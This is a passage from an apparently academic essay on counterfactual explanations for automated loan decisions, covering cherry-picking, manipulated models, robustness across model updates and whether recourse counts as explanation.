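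This reply works only if the model receives the category as an input. If Nora's lender doesn't record ethnicity, we have to decide whether her address, schooling and income would also have been different, and Kasirzadeh and Smart's objection applies in full. A tool like LEWIS can calculate an answer, but only after someone has specified in a diagram what being Latina affects. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask designers to state which account of race they are using, whom they consulted about it and what they hold fixed.

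### Which reading explains the decision?

Baron wants to explain what caused the model's output. On this view, Ana understands the refusal if she correctly identifies the inputs that caused it. How income and postcode affect each other in society is a separate subject.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, agrees that explanations of the model alone can help people audit it or decide whether to trust it, but argues that an explanation meant to guide action must describe the system that the model represents. In one example, a lender grants loans on the basis of income and savings, and people with very large savings also rent safety deposit boxes. A model trained to predict the lender's decisions could learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. Renting a box might then change the model's prediction without changing the lender's decision.

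Beckers adds that an explanation should include what people must not change. The same lender requires income plus five times savings to exceed 225,000, so an applicant with an income of 50,000 and savings of 40,000 qualifies with 250,000. If the lender says only that the applicant's income and initial deposit are sufficient, the applicant may spend 20,000 of the savings, drop to 150,000 and lose the loan. Günther and colleagues' explanation cards would include the same kind of warning.

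Baron and Beckers are answering different questions, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Karimi and colleagues draw the same distinction in their survey, between questions about profiles and questions about actions. If Ana wants to know why the bank refused her, the bank's formula and her three values are enough. If she is deciding whether to take the new job, she also needs to know that taking it would reset her years to 0.

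## What follows when many counterfactuals are valid?

The bank's formula and Ana's three values determine which counterfactuals are valid, but not which one the bank should put in her letter. Suppose she considers only incomes from 30 to 42, two to five years in the job and debts from 0 to 5, all in whole numbers. Of the 312 possible combinations, 244 would get her the loan. Fifteen of these score exactly 40, so she would be refused if any of their changes were smaller. Six of the fifteen leave her years in the job unchanged, four leave her debts unchanged and three leave her income unchanged. The bank could therefore omit any one of the three features from its letter and still give her a true explanation.

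### Why methods give different answers

Researchers want a counterfactual to be close to the original, to change few features and to look like a real case, but these aims often conflict. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, observes that even very similar methods can produce quite different counterfactuals, and that no single method is best. Many methods combine several aims into one total, and according to *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), their designers rarely justify how they combine them. The scaling of the features can also change which counterfactual is nearest, as it did for Ana when the set of applicants changed.

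Chance can also affect which counterfactual a person receives. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiCE that replaces one feature at random with a value from someone else in the data. If that doesn't change the output, it tries two features, then three, and stops at the first counterfactual it finds. The result depends on the seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. For Ana, one seed might produce a counterfactual with an income of 50, and a different seed might produce one with seven years in the job, although smaller changes would have been enough.

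*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares methods on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset with 14 features. A method called SEDC changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, while DiCE changed only their other investments. WIT, which looks up the nearest approved person in the data, changed all 14 features, and another method found no counterfactual. Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching methods. This is true, but four of the features, including sex, appear only in WIT's explanation.

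They also cite a larger test, in which researchers trained two models on each of 40 datasets and used ten counterfactual methods to explain 200 cases per model. For an average case, more than 99.6% of the features were missing from at least one method's explanation, so a provider could nearly always pick an explanation that left out a chosen feature. Including a chosen feature was harder, because only about 62% of the features appeared in at least one explanation. This share ranged from roughly 20% to 100% across the datasets. The type of model made little difference.

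The first figure is so high partly because counterfactuals are short. A method that changes two features out of 14 already leaves out the other 12. The figure also covers only one feature at a time, and a bank that wanted to hide its use of both sex and marital status would need a single explanation that omitted both. The provider still has a lot of freedom, and Goethals and colleagues report that most developers choose between explanations by arbitrary means such as personal preference.

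### Can several answers all be right?

"An income of 42 would have been enough" and "five years in the job would have been enough" don't contradict each other unless one is presented as the only way to get the loan. Besold and Uckelman object to the word "the" in "the correct explanation" because one event can have several explanations and no single answer is sure to explain it to everyone.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, go further and argue that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision, and that even an expert who studied it closely could not find a unique one. Any short account of such a model involves choices about what to measure. This seems right about short accounts, but specific questions about the model still have definite answers. For example, the model either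 would or would not have approved a particular woman if her file had listed her as male, however many other counterfactuals are valid.

Bordt and colleagues think having many valid counterfactuals is harmless when everyone involved wants the same thing. A developer looking for faults in a model can try several explanations and keep whichever helps. But a bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination have opposing interests, so the bank has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest.

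The wording also matters. The bank's letter can accurately present an income of 42 as one of several changes that would have been enough, but it would be misleading to call Ana's income *the* reason, because her two years in the job mattered just as much. Leaving out the other changes does the most harm when knowing about them would have led her to act differently, such as by staying with her employer or making a complaint.

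Providers may have motives besides hiding discrimination for choosing one valid counterfactual over another. Goethals and colleagues describe an employer who tells a rejected applicant that knowing the programming language Python would have got them an interview, and places an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. A provider could also give advice that is easy to follow to the people it wants as customers and nearly impossible advice to everyone else. Each explanation would be true, and the model might treat both groups alike.

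### Alice, Bob and the meaning of cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues illustrate selective reporting with a lender called Bob, whose model uses income, gender and years worked. The model rejects Alice, and when she asks why, Bob writes that it would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. Bob never tells her that the model would also have accepted her if she had identified as male. He had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, and by that standard he should have sent her the gender explanation.

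Their definition of cherry-picking depends on a specification, which consists of the models, the methods for generating counterfactuals, and a ranking with a rule for breaking ties. The models and methods produce a set of candidate counterfactuals for each person, and the ranking orders them.

An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank among the candidates is greater than 1.

Suppose Ana's bank ranks counterfactuals by summed distance. Five years in the job comes first at 1.0, so a letter about an income of 42, at 1.2, would be cherry-picked even if the bank meant well. If the bank ranks them by the number of features changed, the two tie, and the tie-breaking rule determines which comes first. Because the definition of cherry-picking doesn't depend on motives, it can also miss deliberate concealment. Baron's imaginary bank designed its distance measure to keep race out of its letters, but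 it always sends the top-ranked explanation, so its letters don't count as cherry-picked. Hinns and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that the specification is sound and that the provider fixed it beforehand. They leave it to each field to decide what "sound" means.

A provider can also announce a ranking after looking at the candidate counterfactuals. In another of their examples, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and there are five candidate counterfactuals.

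| Changes | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income +€3,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income +€5,000, permanent job, 5 years older | 3 | 1.500 |
| Income +€1,000, permanent job, 1 year older | 3 | 1.025 |
| Income +€10,000, male, 2 years older | 3 | 1.470 |
| Income +€5,000, male, permanent job, 5 years older | 4 | 1.803 |

The candidate in the top row ranks best by number of changes, and it reveals that gender matters. If candidates are ranked by distance instead, the best is the one with a permanent job and €1,000 more, which doesn't mention gender. Distance is a respectable measure, so a provider who had ranked by number of changes could hide the role of gender by switching to distance and claiming to have used it all along. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance".

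### What can an auditor detect?

They consider three levels of access. With full procedural access, an auditor has the provider's code, models, methods, seeds and stated ranking, and can rerun everything. With partial access, the auditor lacks some of this, such as the seeds or the model. With explanation-only access, the auditor has only the letters.

The researchers tested full access on a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, using a random forest and DiCE with ten seeds per person. Bob secretly avoids counterfactuals that change sex, marital status or relationship. If he claims to choose the nearest candidate, rerunning his code on the first ten people is enough to catch him. If he claims to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, rerunning it catches him on none of the first ten people and only 8 of the first 100. Many candidates change the same number of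 features, so he can usually find one that suits him and still ties for the fewest changes.

An auditor who checked all 100 people would still catch him, because a single better-ranked candidate is enough. Clearing him is much harder, because even if every letter matched his stated procedure, he could have tried other seeds, methods or rankings and not disclosed them.

For partial access, the researchers varied the seeds for both the model and the search. They compared 100 matched pairs of DiCE runs on the same 500 people, with one run in each pair allowed to change sensitive features and the other not. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, although having fewer options might be expected to make its explanations worse. DiCE stops at its first success, so a shorter list of features can keep it from making pointless changes. An auditor looking for suspiciously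 poor explanations would have found nothing wrong with those runs.

Hinns and colleagues prove that someone who sees only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking unless something limits which models, methods and rankings the provider might have used. Without such limits, any explanation could be the best one under some specification. Rejected applicants who pooled their letters could still sometimes catch a false claim about the model. For example, if the letters implied that a higher income helps one gender and hurts the other, the model could not be a single weighted sum of income and gender, and the applicants would know that a lender's claim to use one was false.

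These experiments cover one dataset and one family of methods, so the exact figures may not carry over. They also concern detecting cherry-picking, which is harder than detecting the discrimination it hides. An auditor who can run the model can change "female" to "male" in every rejected file and count how many decisions change. Bordt and colleagues argue that testing decisions directly is usually better than testing explanations. Alice can't test decisions this way because she has only Bob's letter.

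### Models built to mislead

Bob leaves his model unchanged and chooses among its counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) had earlier shown that an owner could instead train the model so that the search for counterfactuals gave misleading results. The attack exploited local minima, where search methods like that of Wachter and colleagues can get stuck. An ordinary search on these models led to a distant counterfactual, but a search from a slightly altered input found a much closer one. In a loan example, adding half a year to a man's age was enough to find the closer one.

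The owner can make this small change for a favoured group and give its members advice that is easier to follow. An auditor who runs the search on the original data will see similar average distances for both groups and may conclude that the model treats them equally.

One of their models predicted violent crime in American communities. The average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, but the small alteration reduced the distance for the others to 1.8. This twentyfold reduction was by far the largest. In the other seven combinations of method and dataset, the distance fell by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. The manipulated models were usually about as accurate as normal ones, though some lost two or three percentage points.

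Slack and colleagues tested three defences. Starting the search from a randomly perturbed input cut the largest advantage to a factor of 1.2, but the model trained under that condition was 75% accurate, compared with 81% for the unmanipulated one. Using a smaller network also helped, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Letting the search change fewer features had little effect on accuracy, but could stop it from finding the counterfactual that reveals discrimination.

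They also called for methods that guarantee the best answer, though guarantees are hard to obtain for large networks. Goethals and colleagues later studied manipulation that changes neither the model nor the data, partly because the people who write explanations may not control either.

### What could limit the provider's choice?

One remedy is to give people several different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommended this from the start, and it helps when the provider doesn't know what the person needs. Stefanowski suggests pooling the results of several methods and keeping only the Pareto-optimal counterfactuals, as P2CE does. If too many remain, a further rule can be used to pick one, but someone has to choose the rule. A varied set can still hide discrimination if the provider doesn't let the search change gender.

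More explanations also mean more to read. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) cites user studies in which conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust in the system. A necessary reason can shorten the list. In an example from Amgoud and Cooper, one necessary reason replaces eight sufficient ones, but Ana's refusal has no necessary reason.

A set of counterfactuals can also reveal the model. Suppose the bank tells Ana that an income of 42, five years in the job, or an income of 32 with no debts would each have been just enough. If she knows the bank uses a weighted sum, she can work out the formula. Three more years in the job help her as much as 12 more in income, so each year counts for 4 of income. Earning 2 more and owing 5 less has the same effect, so owing 5 less counts for 10 of income, and each thousand of debt counts for two thousand of income. This helps Ana, but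 a bank that wants to keep its formula secret will resist it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that counterfactuals can let people steal or game a proprietary model.

Another remedy is to publish a fixed procedure before anyone applies, so that the provider can't choose a ranking after seeing the candidate counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues want providers to disclose every setting and seed, and to limit the search by number of steps rather than time, since a time limit gives different results on different computers. They also want each industry to agree on its methods and rankings. Goethals and colleagues propose independent audits and giving the people affected a say in which methods become standard. If the procedure allows only one result for each applicant, an auditor can rerun it and check whether the bank sent that result.

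The drawback is that everyone gets the same kind of explanation, whether or not it suits them. If the procedure uses summed distance, Ana will be told about her years in the job even if her employer is about to offer her a raise. A poor standard could also keep sensitive features out of every letter in the industry. Publication would help anyone who wanted to build a model like those of Slack and colleagues, who assumed that the model's owner knew which search the auditor would run. They point out that regulators often publish their tests, so keeping the search secret may not be realistic.

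The bank could also let people propose the alternatives themselves. Alice could ask whether Bob would have accepted her if she were a man, and Ana could ask what would happen if she changed jobs and earned 45. The bank would have to answer those questions, which removes much of its freedom to choose a convenient contrast. This fits Besold and Uckelman's view that nobody can decide for another person what counts as an explanation.

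But people can only ask about features they know of, and Ana may not know that the bank considers her years in the job. The bank would need to publish a list of its features, and an auditor would have to check that its answers were true. Unlimited questions would also expose the model even faster than a set of counterfactuals. Where discrimination is the concern, a limited version seems worth these drawbacks. The bank would publish its procedure for the standard letter, and applicants would have the right to ask what would have happened with a different gender, race or age on file. This would not catch a model that discriminated through other features, such as a postcode.

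Bordt and colleagues conclude that if we don't want the provider to have any discretion, we have to forbid black boxes and require models that people can understand directly. Ana's bank could meet that requirement by publishing its formula. It could still choose which counterfactual to put in her letter, but she could check the others herself.

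## Do counterfactuals survive a change of model?

Ana can check her letter against a published formula, but she may need three years to follow the advice in it, and by then the bank may use a different formula. Suppose it is this one:

Approve if income + 3 × years in job − 2 × debts ≥ 37

| Case | First formula (needs 40) | Second formula (needs 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28, refuse | 26, refuse |
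| Ana with 5 years in the job | 40, approve | 35, refuse |
| Ana with an income of 42 | 40, approve | 38, approve |
| Ana with no debts and an income of 32 | 40, approve | 38, approve |

Ana doesn't qualify for the loan under either formula now. If she waits until she has five years in the job, she is still 2 points short under the second formula and has to stay another eight months. If she raises her income to 42 instead, she gets the loan under both formulas.

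### A rival model or a later one

The bank could have had both formulas to choose from when it refused Ana. Suppose they predicted repayment equally well overall but disagreed about some applicants, such as Ben, whom only the first approved. When several models are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases, this is called predictive multiplicity, a term that *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) credits to Charles Marx and colleagues. Predictive multiplicity often arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers an algorithm starts from.

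Alternatively, the bank could have had only the first formula at the time and replaced it later, after retraining on newer data. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) distinguishes these two situations. The arithmetic is the same in both, but Ana would have a different complaint. If the bank had replaced the formula, her complaint would be that its advice was out of date, but if it had both formulas all along, it would be that the advice depended on which of two equally good formulas the bank chose.

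### The first experiments

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained linear models and random forests with similar error rates on two credit datasets, then checked whether counterfactuals for one model worked on the others. Two of their methods searched for the smallest change, and a third searched for realistic profiles. The third method's counterfactuals worked on another model more often in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes. For one person with a history of late payments, a smallest-change method produced a counterfactual with one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more payments 60 to 89 days late. The third method's counterfactual had no late payments, which seems more likely to work on any lender's model.

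In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju generated advice from one model, trained a second model of the same type on changed data, and measured how much of the advice failed on the new model. The bail data changed from 1978 records to 1980 records, the school data from Jordan to Kuwait, and the German credit data from a version with errors to a corrected one. The table shows how often advice from Wachter and colleagues' method failed.

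| Model | Bail, two years later | Schools, another country | Credit, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

No type of model gave reliable advice on all three datasets. The school figures deserve the least weight, since each country had fewer than 130 students and a move abroad is a bigger change than most updates. The bail result for logistic regression is more worrying, because almost all the advice failed even though both versions of the model were about 95% accurate. Even advice based on a causal model failed 96% of the time on the credit data with a random forest, though it never failed there with logistic regression.

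Even a trivial change in how a model is trained can make a counterfactual fail. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) retrained neural networks 100 times after removing a single record from the training data, and another 100 times with new random starting weights. The table shows how often counterfactuals failed on the retrained networks when they were chosen for the smallest straight-line distance from the original input, and when they were generated by the researchers' method, Stable Neighbor Search.

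| Dataset | Nearest: one record removed | Nearest: new start | Stable: one record removed | Stable: new start | Distance, nearest and stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 36% | 56% | 0% | 6% | 4.49 and 6.23 |
| Taiwanese credit | 27% | 72% | 0% | 4% | 2.65 and 4.68 |
| US home-equity credit | 55% | 61% | 0% | 0% | 0.11 and 1.71 |
| Seizures | 64% | 77% | 2% | 13% | 8.23 and 9.60 |

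The highest failure rate, 94%, came from another search method on the seizure data. These figures don't show that the retrained networks used different criteria. A nearest counterfactual lies almost on the decision boundary, so about half should fail if retraining moves the boundary slightly and at random. Rates well above half may arise because a search for the nearest approved input tends to find places where one network approves inputs unusually readily, and other networks are unlikely to do so in the same places.

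Rawal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice that requires smaller changes is more likely to fail on average. For deep networks, however, Black and colleagues found that distance alone explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates, and usually about 5% or less. A deep network's decision boundary can fold, so moving away from one part of it may bring the applicant closer to another. Stable Neighbor Search therefore starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches nearby for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly.

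### Planning for the worst model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which they describe as the first method for finding advice that survives changes to the model. It specifies a range of possible models and makes this total as small as possible:

Worst miss by any model in the range + weight × distance from the applicant

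This is a minimax objective, because it minimises a maximum. The program finds the model in the range that gives the current candidate the highest total, adjusts the candidate to lower the total for that model, and repeats both steps until the total stops improving.

Suppose Ana's bank thinks its next formula could give 3 to 5 points per year in the job, with a threshold between 37 and 43. The worst case for her is 3 points and a threshold of 43. She scores 26 on that formula, 17 points short, so she needs either an income of 47 or seven years and eight months in the job. In the units used earlier (median absolute deviations of 10 for income and 3 for years), the higher income is 1.7 away and the longer employment about 1.9. The nearest robust counterfactual therefore changes her income, whereas the nearest one for the original formula changed her years, at a distance of 1.0.

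Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on corrected credit records, business loans from a later period and students from a second school. With neural networks, 47% to 52% of the advice from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked after the model changed, compared with 72% to 97% for ROAR. The changes ROAR recommended were 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. ROAR handles neural networks by fitting a simple linear model near the applicant, which can be inaccurate. On the credit records, 22% of its advice didn't work even on the original network.

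Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, cite recent comparisons in which ROAR showed poor robustness. Their method looks for counterfactuals deep inside the approved region, where many models agree. They train 40 variants of a model on resampled data and record the average probability of approval these variants give each person in the dataset. A second program learns which profiles are common at each level of agreement. The bank chooses a minimum level, such as 90%, and the search looks for a nearby, realistic profile that reaches it. A higher minimum puts the counterfactual further from the applicant. They report better robustness than rival methods, but their method offers no formal guarantee.

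### Guarantees over a set of models

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, do prove a guarantee. They start from the Rashomon set, which contains every model that fits the training data almost as well as the best one. This set is usually too complicated to compute, so they approximate it with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of possible weights. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an application x is:

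Worst score = ordinary score − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

Here ε is how much worse a rival model may fit the data than the best model does, and H describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. The deduction is small for applications whose scores the data determine precisely. If the worst score still reaches the threshold, every model in the ellipsoid approves the application.

As a simplified example, suppose the points per year could be wrong by up to 1, and the threshold by up to 3, if everything else were right. The deduction for someone with y years in the job is then √(y² + 9), or about 3.6 for Ana, so she needs an income of just over 45.6. This is less than the 47 in the previous example because the ellipsoid leaves out models in which both numbers are at their worst values at once. Turbal and colleagues prove that allowing for more models always increases the distance.

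The tests covered neural networks after retraining, after random noise was added to the weights, and after small weight changes chosen to alter predictions. A counterfactual passed only if every changed model gave it the desired outcome. The table shows the share that passed on a diabetes dataset, with the average distance in brackets. T:Rex is the method from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, and PROPLACE restricts its search to realistic profiles.

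| Method | Retraining | Random noise | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 98% (2.15) | 99% (3.05) | 98% (3.22) |
| T:Rex | 94% (2.47) | 90% (4.18) | 94% (4.18) |
| ROAR | 86% (1.86) | 40% (1.86) | 31% (1.86) |
| PROPLACE | 48% (2.01) | 19% (2.01) | 8% (2.01) |

On two credit datasets, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals passed all three tests. These are among the best results so far, but the researchers tuned each method to be robust before the final test, and a bank can't know what its next update will look like. For neural networks, the proof covers only changes to the last layer of weights, not full retraining. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes weaker guarantees for other cases, such as a probability that a counterfactual for a random forest will still hold after retraining.

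A counterfactual that is guaranteed to hold across rival models also has some protection against later ones. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if a few training records change, any model that fits the new data well also fits the old data nearly as well. The extra tolerance needed is proportional to the share of records that changed. Advice that works for every model in a slightly enlarged Rashomon set should therefore survive a small update, but not a larger change such as a recession or a move to another country.

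### Does a failed prediction make a bad explanation?

"If you had been in your job for five years, you would have been approved" describes the formula that refused Ana, so it stays true even if the bank later changes the formula. If she returns with five years in the job and the bank refuses her again, the statement still correctly explains the first refusal, even though following it didn't get her approved.

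Robust advice can be a less accurate explanation of the original decision. If the bank tells Ana that she needed an income of 47, it overstates the requirement, because its formula required only 42. To explain its decision and also give safe advice, the bank may need to send her both numbers.

Predictive multiplicity raises the harder problem of how to tell which explanation is correct when several equally good models explain the data differently, a question Pawelczyk and colleagues quote from the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman was asking about the process that produced the data, but Ana is asking about a decision, so for her the correct model is the one the bank used. She may also want to know whether the bank had good grounds for its decision. If an equally accurate formula would have given 3 points per year, the bank's choice of formula, rather than her repayment prospects, explains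 why three more years would have been enough.

How much of an explanation is accidental depends on what the rival models share. Both formulas refuse Ana, both would approve her for a higher income or longer employment alone, and neither would approve her just for clearing her debts, so they differ only in the amounts they require. Ben is in a worse position because whether he is approved at all depends on which formula the bank picked. The bank could train several equally accurate models and tell applicants which parts of the explanation hold for all of them. An applicant whom half of those models would have approved has good reason to ask the bank to reconsider.

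### Should the bank honour its advice?

Rawal and colleagues describe advice as a promise that the decision-maker should keep, both for the applicant's sake and for its own credibility. Upadhyay and colleagues say that a bank must be able to approve anyone who reapplies after fully following its recommendations. Pawelczyk and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no legal framework for people whose advice had stopped working.

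A bank could object that it only described a past decision. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that researchers commonly assume a stationary world, in which actions that would have worked in the past will also work now. Ana is likely to assume the same unless the letter warns her. If the bank presents the sentence as advice, knowing that she may turn down a better job because of it, it seems unfair for her to bear the whole loss from an update that only the bank controls.

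The reason for the update also matters. If the bank merely retrained its model and got an equally accurate one, applying the old formula to Ana would cost it little on average. But if it has learned that long service predicts repayment less well than it thought, a loan on the old terms could leave her with a debt she can't repay, so an unlimited promise would be unwise even for the applicant.

One way to keep the promise is to add past advice to the training data, so that the next model learns to approve people who follow it. Kostrzewa and colleagues object that this changes how the model is trained and is impossible when someone else manages the model. It also treats people as good borrowers before anyone knows whether they would repay. A simpler way is to keep the old formula and apply it for a stated period to anyone who holds a letter. Robust advice needs no such promise, but it shifts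 the burden to the applicant. Ana would have to earn 47 instead of 42 so that the bank could change its formula freely.

The guarantee has to last at least as long as the advice takes to follow. A one-year guarantee would be useful to Ana if she expects a raise within the year, but not if the letter's advice is to spend three more years in her job.

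## Is recourse a form of explanation?

If the bank promises to honour its letter for three years, the letter is closer to an offer than to an account of why it refused Ana. Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. From "An income of 42 would have been enough", Ana learns something the refusal depended on, can object if the bank has her income wrong, and has a figure to aim for. Many other counterfactuals serve only one of these aims. Philosophers disagree about whether good advice counts as an explanation.

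### Explanations that give no advice

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, compare telling a refused loan applicant that less debt would have led to approval with telling them that being younger would have. Either could be a true explanation, but nobody can act on the second. They also cite a test on a simplified model of criminal risk scores, in which changing a person's race was one of the more common ways to reverse their risk category. Defendants cannot act on this information, but they have good reason to want it.

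Almost everyone agrees that an explanation can fail to give advice, but people disagree about whether a recommendation always provides an explanation. Karimi and colleagues write in their survey that it always provides a contrastive explanation, which they define as a plausible profile that gets the other output. Any action that will get Ana the loan leads to a profile that the bank approves, so their claim clearly follows from this definition. But we can still ask whether every such profile explains the refusal.

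### Advice that does not explain

"Clear your debts and earn 2 more" is sound advice for Ana, because doing so would be just enough to get her the loan. Whether it also explains the refusal depends on what counts as a cause. Her debts are a cause under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, but they are not part of any cause under Halpern's modified version.

A new job shows more clearly that the best explanation and the best advice can be different counterfactuals. If another employer offers Ana 50, she will get the loan even though her years in the job fall to 0. "Take the job" is good advice, but nobody would explain the refusal by saying that she had an income of 30 and two years in the job rather than an income of 50 and none, because her two years counted in her favour. We could keep only the change in income as the explanation, but with her two years unchanged she would need an income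 of 42, not 50.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien worry most about advice that hides the main reason for a decision. Suppose the bank took 15 points off anyone over 60. An older applicant with Cara's income of 42, two years in the job and debts of 5 would score 25, and the bank would refuse them. A program that suggests only feasible changes might tell this applicant to earn 57. The advice would work, but the applicant would not learn that the bank had taken off 15 points for age.

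They draw here on Barocas and colleagues' contrast between recourse and the "principal reasons" that US credit laws have required lenders to give when they refuse credit. Principal reasons are supposed to be the factors that counted against an applicant, and these can differ from the changes that would help, which recourse identifies.

### Is it enough to name something that made a difference?

The case for calling recourse an explanation rests on two premises. The first is that explaining an output means citing something that made a difference to it. The second is that advice that works and includes no needless changes cites something that did. Wachter and colleagues argue similarly that if someone would stop believing p if q were false, then q explains the belief. Karimi and colleagues make a similar argument, treating a model's inputs as the causes of its output and appealing to Lipton's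 difference condition.

For Lewis, any information about an event's causal history explains the event to some extent. On this view, "an income of 57 would have been enough" explains why the older applicant was refused. The explanation is incomplete, but every explanation leaves out most of the causes.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien accept that one counterfactual can both explain and advise, but they deny that explaining well is what makes it good advice. A recourse program keeps the features a person can change and drops the others, however much they mattered to the decision. People also leave causes out of their explanations, but usually because the listener already knows them or they don't bear on the contrast. Filtering for feasibility removes age, race and sex, the causes an applicant is most likely to complain about.

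Whether recourse explains a decision depends on the contrast the applicant has in mind. If the older applicant asks why the bank refused them rather than approving them, their income of 57 is at least part of an answer. But it doesn't explain why the bank refused them when it approved Cara, who has the same income and differs only in age. Recourse therefore usually carries some explanatory information, but the method that selects it doesn't depend on which question the person asked.

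### Why recourse matters even if it explains little

If recourse is not mainly a form of explanation, its value must lie elsewhere, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that it lies in planning. People reach distant goals through chains of steps. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. Algorithms and bureaucracies now control many of these steps, so one refusal can make the whole plan fail. In a New Jersey study that they cite, 42% of people whose driving licences were suspended reported losing their jobs.

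People cannot sensibly make such plans without some assurance that they could reverse a refusal. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore call recourse a robust good, the philosopher Philip Pettit's term for something that provides a benefit across many possible circumstances, not only the actual one. A friend, for example, would still favour you if things went badly. Someone who has recourse in this sense can expect to reverse unfavourable decisions in general. For readers who prefer Kantian ethics, they also argue that respect for human dignity includes respect for people's capacity to choose goals and direct their own lives.

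A counterfactual letter helps Ana reverse one refusal by one bank, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want her to have a standing power to reverse such refusals. They also point out that advice from different institutions can conflict. For example, research universities may tell a new academic who fails to find a post to publish more, while teaching colleges may tell the same person to stop publishing and teach.

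Some advice may do harm even if it is correct. One example is a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only way to qualify is risky surgery. Advising the surgery implies that anyone who declines it has only themselves to blame. An explanation could mention the eyesight without implying this.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien agree that recourse has ethical appeal, but they find that the argument from planning helps little in deciding which advice to send. They turn to the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by their functionings (the things they manage to be or do) and their capabilities (their real opportunities to achieve those functionings). A merely formal possibility does not count as a capability. People also differ in how well they can turn the same resources into achievements.

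Suppose two applicants have the same features as Ana. One is about to receive a promotion, while the other cares for a parent and can't work longer hours. The first can realistically reach an income of 42 and the second can do so only in principle, but every distance measure gives the same result for both. The capability approach therefore favours varied advice that takes account of a person's circumstances.

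On this view, designers of recourse programs should learn from recommendation systems, which profile each user to pick a few suitable items from a very large number. Good advice might lie far from the decision boundary. How to present that advice would be a separate question, and tests on people might show that counterfactuals are not the best way.

One could reply that planning also requires understanding. Suppose Ana aims for 42 but her employer will pay no more than 38. If she knows that a year in the job counts as much as 4 in income, she will see that one more year is enough, because 38 + 12 − 10 = 40. If she knows only the target, she may give up. The bank could send her new advice whenever her situation changes, but then she would depend on the bank at each step and have little of the self-direction that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want for her. Karimi and colleagues seem right to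 say that people have recourse when they can both understand a decision and act on it. Advice and explanation are different, but a person who has to adapt a plan needs some of each.

### Explanation hacking

In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further, arguing that the trend towards feasible, actionable explanations has ethical costs and that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding instead. The name recalls p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports whichever one gives a significant result. In explanation hacking, a decision-maker picks whichever of the many true counterfactuals serve its own interests.

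Their argument depends on three premises: a refusal has many valid counterfactuals, the decision-maker chooses among them, and its interests differ from the applicant's. Recourse gives the decision-maker a respectable reason for its choice. A bank that leaves age out of its letters can truthfully say that nobody can act on their age. It doesn't even have to cherry-pick by departing from its own published ranking, because a rule that admits only feasible changes already hides any role age played.

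Advice to earn more also presupposes that the decision was acceptable and that the applicant should adapt. If the bank wrongly took 15 points off for age, the bank should change instead. And because people follow such advice, a company can use it to influence what they do with their money or education, which may be objectionably paternalistic even when the advice is in their interest.

One reply, from Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's proposal, is that the bank could call its advice advice, since much of the deception comes from presenting it as the reason for the decision. If the bank said "Here is one way to qualify," it would make no claim about why it refused anyone. This would remove the false impression, but it would not give the older applicant the missing fact. The bank would still owe them an explanation, and its interests would still affect which one it chose.

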